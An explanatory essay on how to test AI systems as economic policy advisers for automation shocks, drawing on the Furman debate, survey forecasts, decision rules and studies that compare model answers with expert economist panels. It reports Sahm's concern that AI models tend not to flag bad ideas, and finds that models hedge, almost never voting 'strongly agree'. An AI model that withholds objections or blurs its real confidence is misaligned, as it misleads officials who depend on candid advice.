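# Testing AI Systems as Economic Policy Advisers on Automation Shocks

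## AI economic advice and the missing answer key

Governments employ economists to work out what is happening in the economy, what is likely to happen next and which policies would help. In the United States, the Council of Economic Advisers, a White House staff of about 35, does part of this work for the president. AI systems can now do much of this work too, but it is hard to tell whether their advice is good, especially for events with few precedents, such as a burst of automation that puts many people out of work.

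The matter became a public dispute in October 2026. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, had just launched Econvitals, a website of economic data and analysis. He built it in his spare time with the AI system Claude, some cross-checking by OpenAI's Codex and a little help from research assistants. Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, reported that Furman, given a choice between 20 council staff members and the AI systems of the day, would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Furman said people would still have to sit in meetings and talk to the press and Congress, but that had been a fraction of the work. He rated AI above any human on matters of fact, if it was properly used and backed by fact-checking agents, but considered it less creative than the best people.

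Three days later Irwin (2026), in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, collected the replies. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, called its work "highly bespoke" because a White House wants to know how a jobs report fits the president's agenda and that day's trip to Iowa. He doubted that AI would ever read a room well. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who had worked under Furman, listed what Furman's junior staff went on to do and asked, in effect, where the next generation would come from. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, found it empowering that a senior person with an idea no longer depends on anyone, but she also feared that the old experts would retire, no young ones would replace them and AI would supply the ideas. Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, had built AI tools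 at two federal offices. Research there became faster and better, demand for it rose, and the offices needed more economists.

Sahm then took the argument further in a column for Bloomberg. According to a Chinese account of the column, 凤凰网's *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), she argues that the council's most important job is to stop bad ideas, and that AI models tend not to point them out. Her example is a memo that the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote as a council staffer in the 1960s, against a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. She also recalls that during her own time at the council, seven years into a recovery, the president wanted to know why nearly half of Americans still could not find $400 in an emergency without borrowing or selling something. The staff went through every dataset they could find and wrote several memos. In Sahm's view, AI would have sped up the data work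 but could not have written a better answer, because nobody had one at the time.

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) stood by the claim on 1 November and extended it, saying that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did when he ran it. He thinks AI directed by senior economists could do 95 percent of the job he held as a junior staffer in the 1990s, when he wrote short analyses, tracked the data and worked on the administration's forecast. In his view, whether AI can do a job depends on the type of work. A junior economist mostly writes on a computer and emails the result, while the chair mostly briefs, testifies and persuades. He claimed only that his view was "not so obviously wrong".

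Much of this argument is about staffing, and neither side offered a test. Furman and his critics both rely on their own experience and the output they have seen. Furman also separates reproducing what the council did from working out what to do in future, and he calls the second question more important. Anyone who doubts an AI-written memo on last month's inflation can compare it with earlier memos written by people, but no such comparison exists for advice on a situation no country has faced.

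### Language models, agents and automation shocks

A large language model, or "model" for short, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search, data and code. Furman's Paperwright, a system that writes economics papers, is one such agent. Given a prompt as short as one word, it picks a question, finds data, runs the analysis, writes the paper and sends it through its own referees. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*, Furman (2026) described how he typed one sentence about the British minimum wage one morning in November, taught a class, had lunch and found 90 pages waiting. The host, Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute, asked how anyone can decide which studies to believe if every side in a debate can have a competent-looking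 one overnight.

An automation shock is a fast rise in the share of work that machines can do at competitive cost, large enough to move employment, wages or output. Economists take the possibility seriously. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence open letter on the economics of AI, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The letter named "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. Within days the list had nearly 2,000 names, and Axios reported that Furman's was among them.

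Three measures come up constantly in advice on such a shock. Productivity is output per hour of work. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits; the rest goes to the owners of firms, land and machines. If output per hour doubles while hourly pay stays the same, the labour share halves. The labour force participation rate is the share of the adult population that is working or looking for work. It matters because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking. If 59 out of 100 adults work and 3 are looking, participation is 62 percent and unemployment is 3 out of 62, or 4.8 percent. If 5 of the workers then lose their jobs and all look for new ones, unemployment jumps to 12.9 percent. If all 5 give up looking instead, unemployment rises only to 5.3 percent while participation falls to 57 percent, so an adviser who watches only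 the unemployment rate will miss most of the job losses.

Automation lowers the demand for labour when machines take over tasks, but it also raises that demand by creating new tasks and by making products cheaper, so that people buy more. A review of the debate from the Carnegie Endowment describes an "excited" camp that expects large productivity gains to increase demand for human work, and an "alarmed" camp that fears AI will take over entire jobs. History gives some support to the excited camp. Combine harvesters replaced farm workers and telephone networks replaced switchboard operators, yet over the centuries technology has driven the great rise in living standards, as the economist Steinsson remarked in a Brookings podcast (2025).

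The effect of AI on hours of work depends partly on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI doubles output per hour in some line of work, and the price falls by half. If customers then buy twice as much, hours stay the same. If they buy three times as much, hours rise by half, and if they buy only 20 percent more, hours fall by 40 percent. In Mulligan's offices, demand evidently grew faster than output per hour. In his example of a ten-person council, Furman assumes instead that a president wants about as many memos as before. Across a whole economy, the effect also depends on how fast new tasks appear and whether the people who lost the old ones can do them.

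### The four parts of a piece of advice

Economic policy advice combines a diagnosis of what is happening, a forecast, a claim about what a policy would cause and a value judgment. Different evidence bears on each, so whether the advice was right is too coarse a question to test.

In early 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Kevin Warsh, then expected to become chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed), were making an argument for lower interest rates that had several distinct steps. They said that AI would make workers more productive, that the economy could therefore grow faster without raising inflation, and that the Fed should cut rates immediately, ahead of the change. Dudley (2026) summarized and rejected their argument in *AI Is No Excuse for the Fed to Cut Interest Rates*.

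The diagnosis here is that AI is giving the economy more room to grow. A diagnosis has a right answer in principle, and economists can look for it in statistics on output and hours, surveys of firms, and comparisons of early and late adopters, but the answer tends to come late. Productivity had surged by the middle of 2026, but in Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026), the Fed's Daly said that it was hard to link the surge directly to AI and that companies said they had not seen the gains yet. Evidence on jobs has been no clearer. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a review of recent studies, judged it inconclusive. Part of the trouble is that studies often start from how "exposed" a job is to AI, and as Jed Kolko explained in an interview with EconoFact (2026), exposure can mean that AI does the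 task or that it helps the person who does it.

Economic advice can fail because it starts from a wrong diagnosis. Central banks usually treat rising unemployment as slack, meaning idle workers whom more spending would put back to work, and respond by cutting interest rates. Fed Governor Lisa Cook warned that in an AI-driven productivity boom, a rise in unemployment might not indicate slack, according to a Bloomberg report cited in MishTalk's *Fed’s Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI Job Losses*. Lower rates might then fail to help the unemployed without also raising inflation. Two advisers can therefore give opposite advice based on the same unemployment figure without either making an error of logic.

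A forecast can be checked once its date has passed, provided that the forecaster named a quantity, a date and a probability. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that 10 percent job displacement within a decade is likely. By 2036 somebody could check whether that happened, after settling what counts as displacement. The word "likely" is harder to check, because if it means 70 percent, a decade without much displacement would not show that Acemoglu was wrong. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the forecaster turns out to be right. About 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance should happen. Policy advice also relies heavily on conditional forecasts, which state what will happen *if* some event or policy comes about, and nobody can check these directly when the condition is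 never met.

Bessent and Warsh's advice implies that an early interest rate cut would leave the country better off than no cut. An accurate inflation forecast would not establish that, because the claim compares what would happen with the cut to what would happen without it. The best evidence for such causal claims comes from experiments that assign a policy at random, or from historical events that come close to doing so. A city could award places on a retraining course by lottery and compare winners with losers. That would test a claim about the course, but not the larger claim, made by economists in one survey, that retraining could raise workforce participation by a percentage point if AI progressed rapidly. At that scale, millions of retrained workers would compete for the same openings. A lottery could not test an interest rate cut either, because the cut would apply to the whole country.

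Without an experiment, one can ask experts. Academic economists mostly dismissed Warsh's argument in a snap poll by the *Financial Times*, according to the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*. Researchers have also compared models' answers with economists' votes. Polls are useful for learning what well-informed people believe, but those people could all be wrong about something new.

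The value judgment is how much of one good to give up for another. Suppose everyone agrees that a cautious policy would leave unemployment at 7 percent and inflation at 2 percent, while a bold one would leave both at 5 percent. Someone who considers a point of either equally bad gets a total of 9 for the cautious policy and 10 for the bold one, and chooses the cautious policy because its total is lower. Someone who counts unemployment double gets 16 and 15, and chooses the bold policy. Economists call this kind of formula a loss function. No data can show that its weights are false, but a tester can check whether an adviser states them, applies them consistently, and uses those of the government that asked for advice.

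### Why the whole has no ground truth

Advice on an automation shock can't be marked like a spelling test, because it has no ground truth, which is an independently known correct answer to compare a response with. More data would remove only some of the reasons for this.

The most stubborn obstacle to grading this advice is that a country goes through each shock only once, under one policy. The effect of a policy on employment, for example, is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, where *Y*₁ is employment with the policy and *Y*₀ is employment without it, in the same country in the same years. Only one of the two can be observed. Economists estimate the other from other places or other times, and then argue over whether those are similar enough. The writer Matthew Yglesias, for instance, blames the sluggish job market of the Obama years on policymakers who feared inflation and settled for a slow recovery, rather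 than on automation such as cash machines. He points to 2020, when other policymakers chose differently and employment came back fast. The comparison is reasonable, but the earlier slump followed a financial crisis and the later one a pandemic, so the shock changed along with the policy.

Delay makes the advice even harder to grade. Retraining or school reform may take a decade to show its full effect, and the signatories of the July letter were looking ten years ahead. Irwin notes that what counts as routine analysis changes with each new version of the leading models. A model would be long out of use by the time anyone could grade its advice on such a policy.

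Governments also tend to act because a shock has hit, so policy and damage appear together in the data. Suppose automation pushes unemployment in one region from 5 to 10 percent, and the government responds with wage subsidies that bring it down to 9. A neighbouring region has no shock and no subsidies, and stays at 5. When the two regions are compared afterwards, the subsidies seem to go with four extra points of unemployment, even though they removed one. An adviser, human or machine, that has learned many such correlations without their causes will advise against a policy that works.

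People also change their behaviour when policy changes. This is the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976: a regularity in past data reflects how people acted under the old policy, and it may break once a government tries to exploit it. The usual illustration is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Let

*u* = 5 − 0.5 × (*π* − *π*ᵉ),

where *u* is the unemployment rate, *π* is inflation and *π*ᵉ is the inflation that people expect, all in percent. As long as people expect 2 percent, inflation of 4 percent brings unemployment down to 4. An adviser who knew only those years would recommend 4 percent inflation for good. But workers and firms notice, and build 4 percent into their wage bargains. The bracket goes to zero, unemployment returns to 5, and the extra inflation stays.

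An estimate of how many workers laid off because of automation look for new jobs could fail in the same way. It may be quite accurate under today's unemployment benefits but worthless under a permanent guaranteed income, which would change the choice those workers face. Bessent and Warsh made a related complaint when they urged the Fed not to rely on forecasting models trained on data from an earlier time, although in their case technology breaks the old pattern and policy follows. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* likewise lists among the Fed's tasks establishing how far it can trust its usual policy guides as AI advances. The same problem applies to language models, because they also learned from text about past economies.

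Even if all these problems were solved, people would still disagree about goals. Automation widens the disagreement because it raises questions that interest-rate decisions mostly do not, such as whether a job is worth protecting for its own sake when other income could replace the wage, or how much of the gain from automation should go to the people who lost out.

### Why outcomes do not settle it

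A practical person may object that all this is too subtle. Take the advice, wait, and see whether things go well.

The inflation rate of August 2026 is a poor test of the argument for cutting interest rates that February. US inflation stood at 3.4 percent in August, and the Fed responded with its first rate rise in over three years, according to EconoFact's *Inflation, the Fed, Tariffs, and AI* (2026). In November, Lachman (2026), in *Kevin Warsh’s Steady Hand at the Fed*, still saw troublingly high inflation and a robust labour market. But the war in Iran had disrupted oil supplies and kept gasoline prices high. The argument for cuts may still have been poor, but it concerned AI and productivity, which the oil price does not test.

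An adviser chooses among risks, so good advice can end badly and bad advice can end well. If one policy works four times out of five and the alternative works twice out of five, recommending the first is right, even though it will fail one time in five. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of an adviser's quality. Suppose a good adviser's policies succeed 70 percent of the time and a mediocre one's 50 percent, and that an adviser is equally likely to be either. One success raises the probability that the adviser is good to only 58 percent. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take roughly 36 independent episodes on average, which is more automation shocks than any country will have or any model will stay in service for.

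This is also why AI's record in other fields is a weak guide. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That test covered AI research, not economics, and Kapoor and his colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But a computer can check a mathematical proof, so success in mathematics does not tell us whether a model gives sound advice on wage subsidies. Furman's confidence in AI's factual reliability also concerns claims that can be checked. A fact-checking agent can confirm in the official statistics that participation fell by two points, but no source records what participation would have done under a different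 policy.

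## Writing an automation-shock scenario

A scenario is a written description of an economic situation that the tester gives to the adviser, with data, a time frame and a set of policies to choose from. Without one, a tester who asks whether the government should pay for retraining as AI spreads will learn little from the answer. Yes and no are both defensible, because the question doesn't specify how much AI will be able to do, how soon firms will use it or what the government wants. A scenario specifies these things, so that advisers who disagree are answering the same question, though it doesn't supply a right answer.

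### What a scenario has to fix

A scenario must first specify what machines can do. If AI can keep a firm's books but robots cannot yet look after the elderly, it is sensible to pay bookkeepers to train as carers. But if machines can do both, the same training prepares people for work that is about to disappear.

The speed of adoption matters just as much, since firms may take years to start using a machine that already works. Suppose automation will remove 10 percent of a country's jobs, and 3 percent of workers retire each year. If the jobs disappear over ten years, the loss is about 1 percent a year, and employers could absorb it by leaving some retirees' jobs unfilled. If they disappear over two years, the loss is 5 percent a year, and layoffs are unavoidable. An adviser could therefore reasonably recommend doing very little if it assumes slow adoption, or emergency income support if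 it assumes fast adoption.

The sectors and places matter too. Grants for moving house may help if the losses fall on call centres in a few towns, but they are of little use if every town loses jobs at once. The time frame can reverse the verdict on a policy. A two-year training course may look like a failure after one year, while people are still out of work to attend it, and a success after ten, once it has helped them find jobs. The choice of data can also reverse the verdict, for instance if the data include unemployment but leave out labour force participation.

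The scenario must say how each policy on the menu is funded, because a basic income funded by a sales tax is a different policy from one funded by a tax on capital. It must also state the government's goals. A government that wants as many people as possible in work may prefer a job guarantee, while one that cares mainly about poverty may prefer cash payments.

Some omissions from a scenario are harder to spot, such as how the government runs public services as the country gets richer. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modeled how automation affects government budgets in the European Union. In their main case, the share of tasks that machines perform rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and by 2.5 points in public services such as schools and hospitals. Output grows by 12 to 14 percent. The deficit either rises by 0.87 percent of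 value added (roughly, GDP) or falls by 1.54 percent of it, depending only on how the government runs public services as the country gets richer.

The change in the deficit is

Δ*b* = 1.196 × Δ*E* − 0.174 × Δ*L*,

where *E* is spending on public services and *L* is labour income, both as percentages of value added. The 0.174 is the gap between the EU's average tax rates on labour income (37.0 percent) and capital income (19.6 percent), so the state loses revenue when income moves from workers to owners. The 1.196 is there because a euro that goes to public services instead of private consumption costs the state the euro plus about 20 cents in consumption tax. If the government expands services as people come to want more of them, *E* barely changes and the lost labour tax accounts for almost all of the larger deficit. If it provides only the same services as before, *E* falls by about two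 points, which more than makes up for the lost tax. Whether the country can afford a new income transfer after the shock may therefore depend on a sentence about schools and hospitals that a tester could easily leave out.

### What economists expect from slow, moderate and rapid progress

Testers can build on the three scenarios of AI progress in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed five groups about these scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average.

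Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes good literature reviews and handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all such jobs that would take up to five days, could replace nearly all of a firm's customer service staff, and can drive a taxi anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, no human freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform it, it can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots do housework and factory work better than most people. A capability counts only if AI delivers it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

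The economists estimated the chance that a panel of experts in 2030 would choose each scenario description as the best match. Their average estimates were 38.6 percent for the slow scenario, 47.4 percent for the moderate one and 14.0 percent for the rapid one. The question also showed them an earlier panel's estimates of roughly 30, 48 and 22 percent, which may have influenced their answers.

The economists then made four forecasts of each measure of the US economy: one all things considered, and one conditional forecast for each of the three scenarios. These are their median answers, all things considered and under rapid progress:

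| | Latest figure | 2050, all things considered | 2030, rapid | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year (%) | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Labour force participation (%) | 62.6 | 58.3 | 59.3 | 55.0 |
| Labour share (%) | 55.5 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 45.0 |
| Wealth of the richest tenth (% of total) | 71.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

Even under rapid progress, the economists expected changes with precedents in American history. Growth would approach that of the postwar boom, and wealth would be about as concentrated as in the late 1930s. AI experts expected higher annual growth by 2050, 5.3 percent, but a similar participation rate of 54 percent. The economists were also very unsure, with a typical 80 percent range of 45.5 to 61 percent for participation in the rapid case in 2050.

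The survey's scenarios describe capability and leave adoption open, as respondents were told. That suits a survey meant to find out what economists think about adoption. It would be a problem in a test of advice, because two advisers could read the same rapid scenario and assume very different rates of job loss.

### Six policies and who supports them

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies and specified the funding for each.

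| Policy | What it does, and its funding | Economists in favour (%) | Public in favour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | Up to $25,000 a year for up to two years of training; a 0.5 percent payroll tax | 71.8 | 78.5 |
| Modernized unemployment insurance | 75 percent of former pay for up to 18 months; higher payroll taxes on employers | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| Universal basic income | $1,000 a month for every adult citizen; a 15 percent value-added tax | 37.4 | 47.9 |
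| "Manhattan Project" for AI | About $120 billion a year to speed up AI; a 0.7 percent value-added tax | 34.6 | 44.6 |
| Compute tax | $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy AI electricity use; the revenue goes to consumers | 30.5 | 55.2 |
| Job guarantee | A federal job at $15 an hour or more for any adult who wants one; a 0.5 percent value-added tax | 13.7 | 57.1 |

The paper's text puts economists' support for the AI project at 55.8 percent, but its chart appears to show that figure for the AI experts and 34.6 percent for the economists. A summary by the research team, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also reports that 56.8 percent of economists opposed the job guarantee and 45.9 percent opposed the compute tax.

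Economists predicted that the job guarantee would raise participation more than any other policy, but they liked it least. They expected better unemployment insurance to change neither growth nor participation, yet most supported it, some because they saw it as a social stabilizer. So we can't infer an adviser's recommendations from its forecasts without also knowing its goals. Economists who opposed the basic income worried that people would work less, but they also objected to the 15 percent tax that would fund it, so some of them might accept the same payment with different funding.

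The question about support did not say which AI scenario to assume. A respondent who backed retraining assuming slow progress may not have disagreed with one who rejected it assuming rapid progress. Several economists wrote that rapid automation might overwhelm retraining programmes. For a test of advice, it would be better to ask about support separately for each scenario.

### What the economists disagree about

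Two economists may forecast different growth rates because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to affect the economy differently. To separate these causes, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts, pooled the distributions and divided the variance, or spread, by source. For GDP growth in 2030, about 84 percent of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy made up 16.1 percent, and disagreement about how likely that level was made up only 0.3 percent. For participation in 2050, disagreement about AI's effects made up 39.7 percent of the variance, and disagreement about the likelihood of each AI level made up 0.2 percent.

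This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that the disagreement is about AI and not economics. The method tilts the result somewhat toward economics because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so a dispute over which of those is more likely counts as a dispute about economics. But the median growth forecasts for the two are only 0.6 points apart, so separating them would probably not change much. Respondents may also have imagined different AI systems when they read the same text. Karger and his colleagues concede this but think the effect is small, because most people who departed from the descriptions made the same assumptions, which were faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

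The finding means that advisers will still disagree about how quickly new jobs appear and how institutions respond, even if the scenario describes the machines in detail. It must therefore either specify those things or ask advisers to state their assumptions.

### Checks on the answers, and the survey's limits

The researchers ran seven checks on each person's answers. The clearest compared the overall forecast with the three conditional ones. Someone who expects growth of 2, 3 or 4 percent depending on the scenario cannot sensibly expect 5 percent overall. Another check compared the overall forecast with the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability the person gave each scenario. Its threshold, as printed, is very loose. It would flag an overall growth forecast of 2.5 percent only if the weighted average were above 15 percent or below −10 percent.

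Other checks flagged forecasts that did not move steadily from slow to rapid, effects that changed direction between 2030 and 2050, implausible values such as participation below 25 percent, and job shares and unemployment that added up to more than 100 percent. One check flagged anyone who predicted an effect in the opposite direction from more than 85 percent of respondents. This measures conformity more than logic, although the researchers told people they could keep any answer they believed.

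The researchers invited the experts and superforecasters, but not the public, to correct flagged answers. They excluded forecasts only for failing the range check. That left 64 of the 69 economists in the main growth results, but only 261 of the 401 members of the public. The exclusions hardly changed the economists' median forecasts. Similar rules from probability theory can test an AI adviser's answers for consistency.

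The sample is the survey's main weakness. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey and 121, or 2.5 percent of those contacted, met the criteria. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists that the researchers had hoped to include. Sixty percent of the economists were based in Europe, although the questions concerned the United States, and they had less experience than the economists who did not take part. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to under-represented groups. The weighting lowers the median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress from 58 percent to 55 percent.

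The probabilities may also have gone out of date quickly. A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. The panels had different members, so the date may not explain the whole difference. The two panels differed much less in their forecasts for any given scenario.

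### Setting the size of the shock

An automation scenario has to translate a description of what machines can do into an amount of lost work. Bastani and colleagues used past changes in the labour share as a benchmark. Nobody records the share of tasks that machines perform, but statisticians record the labour share, and in this economic model every task takes an equal share of a sector's costs. If machines take over another 1 percent of a sector's tasks, its labour share falls by one percentage point. Earlier studies found that labour shares had fallen by about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year in recent decades, including a drop of about 5 points in the world's corporate sector between 1975 and 2012.

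The researchers chose shocks of 1, 5 and 10 points to the private sector. A 1-point shock equals five to ten years of past change, and a 10-point shock is larger than the whole historical decline. A 5-point shock would take 25 to 50 years at the past pace, so a scenario that fits it into five years assumes automation will move five to ten times as fast as before. A scenario should state that multiple, because it is easier to judge than "5 points" alone. The true multiple may be higher, since labour shares have also fallen for reasons other than automation.

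In the budget example, the rule for public services matters more than the size of the shock. When public services automate half as fast as the private sector, the three shocks raise the deficit by 0.17, 0.87 and 1.77 percent of value added if services grow with demand, and cut it by 0.31, 1.54 and 3.11 percent if services stay fixed. Under either rule, a larger shock changes the deficit more, but in the same direction.

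In the economic model that Bastani and colleagues use, everyone who wants work finds it, so this yardstick cannot show how many people lose their jobs. The survey is more helpful. Economists expected labor force participation in 2050 to be 59.2 percent after slow progress and 55.0 percent after rapid progress. Among about 270 million American adults, that 4.2-point gap is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. A tester could use 59 percent for a mild shock, 55 percent for a serious one, and 45.5 percent, the bottom of the economists' range, for a severe one. Giving an adviser all three would show at what point, if any, it changes its recommendation.

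### Policies for different levels of severity

A recommendation can reasonably change with the size of the shock. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, published a policy framework for the United States in June with three tiers, each linked to a level of unemployment. At about 5 percent, it favours preparation through investment accounts that give every American a stake in growth, insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, training grants, and tax credits for firms that redeploy staff. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically, support workers in the hardest-hit industries, pay for basic needs once benefits run out, and back rules that slow displacement. If unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, it proposes long-term income support and lists options such as a basic income, public wealth funds and taxes on AI use, without yet endorsing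 any of them.

Unemployment is a simple trigger, but it could miss the shock that economists expect. Their median forecast for the rapid scenario is that participation falls to 55 percent by 2050 while unemployment reaches only 6 percent, still close to Anthropic's lowest tier. Anthropic also tells governments to watch participation, wages and the labour share, but gives no thresholds for them.

The framework also distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for human work. Some early measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one, because they strengthen the link between income and employment when society may need to loosen it. If a scenario with 10 percent unemployment does not say how long the shock lasts, one adviser could recommend tax credits for keeping staff, another could warn against them, and both could be right. If nobody in the scenario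 would know the duration yet, the scenario should say so and ask for probabilities. The framework should not serve as an answer key, because it contains one company's judgments and that company's AI systems may be among the advisers under test.

### A worked decision

Suppose a government must choose between retraining and a broad income transfer before it knows how fast AI will progress. The losses below are invented and represent everything the government dislikes about an outcome, including the cost of the policy.

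| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Income transfer | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Retraining works well if most people can find new jobs and badly if they cannot. The transfer is expensive but equally useful in every case. One common rule is to choose the policy with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of its losses weighted by the probability of each case. With the economists' probabilities, retraining has an expected loss of

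0.386 × 2 + 0.474 × 4 + 0.140 × 12 ≈ 4.3.

The transfer's expected loss is 5, so retraining wins. An adviser who gives the three cases 30, 40 and 30 percent gets a different answer:

0.30 × 2 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.30 × 12 = 5.8.

The transfer is now the better choice, although only a belief about AI has changed. If the slow and moderate cases keep their relative weights from the survey, the choice switches to the transfer when the probability of the rapid case reaches about 21 percent. A quarter of the surveyed economists gave that case 20 percent or more. The medians from the February panel were 25, 50 and 20 percent. Scaled up to add to 100, they give retraining an expected loss of about 5.2, just high enough to favour the transfer. The forecasts of two panels of economists in the same winter would therefore have supported opposite policies.

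Some people do not trust their probabilities enough to use them this way, and prefer to minimize the largest regret. Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen policy and the loss from the best policy for the case that actually occurs. Retraining is the best policy in the slow and moderate cases, so its regret there is zero. In the rapid case, its loss is 12 and the transfer's is 5, so its regret is 7. The transfer's regret is 3 in the slow case, 1 in the moderate case and zero in the rapid case. Its largest regret is therefore 3, and people who use this rule would choose the transfer whatever the probabilities are.

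A recommendation alone therefore reveals little about an adviser. One adviser may choose the transfer because it assigns a fairly high probability to rapid progress, and another because its rule is to limit regret. A third may choose it by mistake, after accepting the economists' probabilities and stating that its rule is to minimize expected loss. A test that records only the choice would give all three the same mark, so it should also ask for the adviser's probabilities and decision rule. It should either supply the losses or ask the adviser to state them, because two advisers who agree on the probabilities may disagree about whether the loss from retraining in the rapid case is 12 or 6. If it is 6, retraining has an expected loss of 3.5 with the economists' probabilities and 4.0 with the more pessimistic ones, and its largest regret is 1, so it is the best choice on all three measures.

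## Comparing AI advice with expert economists

When there is no answer key, a tester can put the same questions to an AI system and a panel of good economists and count how often they agree. The argument that the AI's advice is sound rests on two premises, that the experts' shared judgment is the best available proxy for the truth and that the AI matches it. Either premise may be false. The argument also assumes that a system that matched experts on old questions will give good answers to new ones.

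Even modest weaknesses in the premises add up. Suppose a panel's majority is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, and a model sides with the majority 65 percent of the time, whether or not the majority is right. The model is then right on

0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.59,

or 59 percent of questions, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

### How far to trust a panel

A panel can be much more reliable than its members. If 41 economists vote on a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this kind of result in 1785. If each economist has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 10 percent of the time. If all 41 rely on the same study, their votes carry no more information than one vote.

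Economists have had decades to find each other's mistakes on subjects such as tariffs, so a model that rejected their consensus there would need a very good argument. They have not had that chance with a large automation shock. They also know the same history, in which new machines did not cause lasting mass unemployment, so most of them could make the same mistake if AI breaks that pattern.

Little direct evidence exists on how often economists are right, because collecting it requires questions with known answers. *EconCausal* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, includes a small comparison in which three economists each answered ten questions per task, with the same instructions as the models. They scored lower than both groups of models on the first task, but the ranking varied across tasks. Thirty answers per task are too few to support firm conclusions, because a score of 50 percent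 would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The economists also worked alone, whereas the case for a panel rests on its combined vote.

### How closely models match the panels

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) tested whether AI models match expert economists. They used polls from three panels of prominent academic economists (US, European and finance) run by the Clark Center at the University of Chicago. In each poll, the experts read a statement about the economy, choose one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers collected 45,983 responses from 179 experts to 885 questions, from November 2011 to January 2026.

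The researchers then put the same questions to 15 models, three each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. The prompt told each model to act as an expert academic economist, pick one of the five answers, give its reasons in a sentence or two and state its confidence. A model scored an exact match if it picked the modal vote, the answer that more panel members chose than any other. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash did best, at 64.6 percent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 63.6 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 58.9 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.1 came last at 45.2 percent. Newer models did not always do better, since Grok 4.1 scored almost 14 points below Grok 4.

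Most models came within one step of the panel's most common vote on about 90 percent or more of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 96.6 percent. These rates are less impressive than they look because "agree" is next to both "strongly agree" and "uncertain". A program that always answered "agree" would be within one step on every question except those where the most common vote was "disagree" or "strongly disagree". Studies that report a match rate should also report that program's score.

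The models chose "strongly agree" in only 0.1 percent of cases, or about a dozen of more than 13,000 answers, while experts chose it in 13.1 percent. Excluding the 17.9 percent of expert responses that were "no opinion", an option the models did not have, experts strongly agreed in 16 percent of cases and agreed in 41 percent. The models answered "agree" 60 percent of the time. An adviser that almost never answers "strongly agree" can't show a minister whether economists merely lean towards a policy or consider the matter settled.

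To check whether the models' reasons were as mild as their votes, Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a typical justification for each of the five answers to each question. They converted these justifications and the models' own reasons into numerical form, measured the similarity between the two, and turned the results into probabilities. "Strongly agree" received 22 percent of the total probability and "strongly disagree" received 14 percent. The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that training models to be neutral discourages strong votes.

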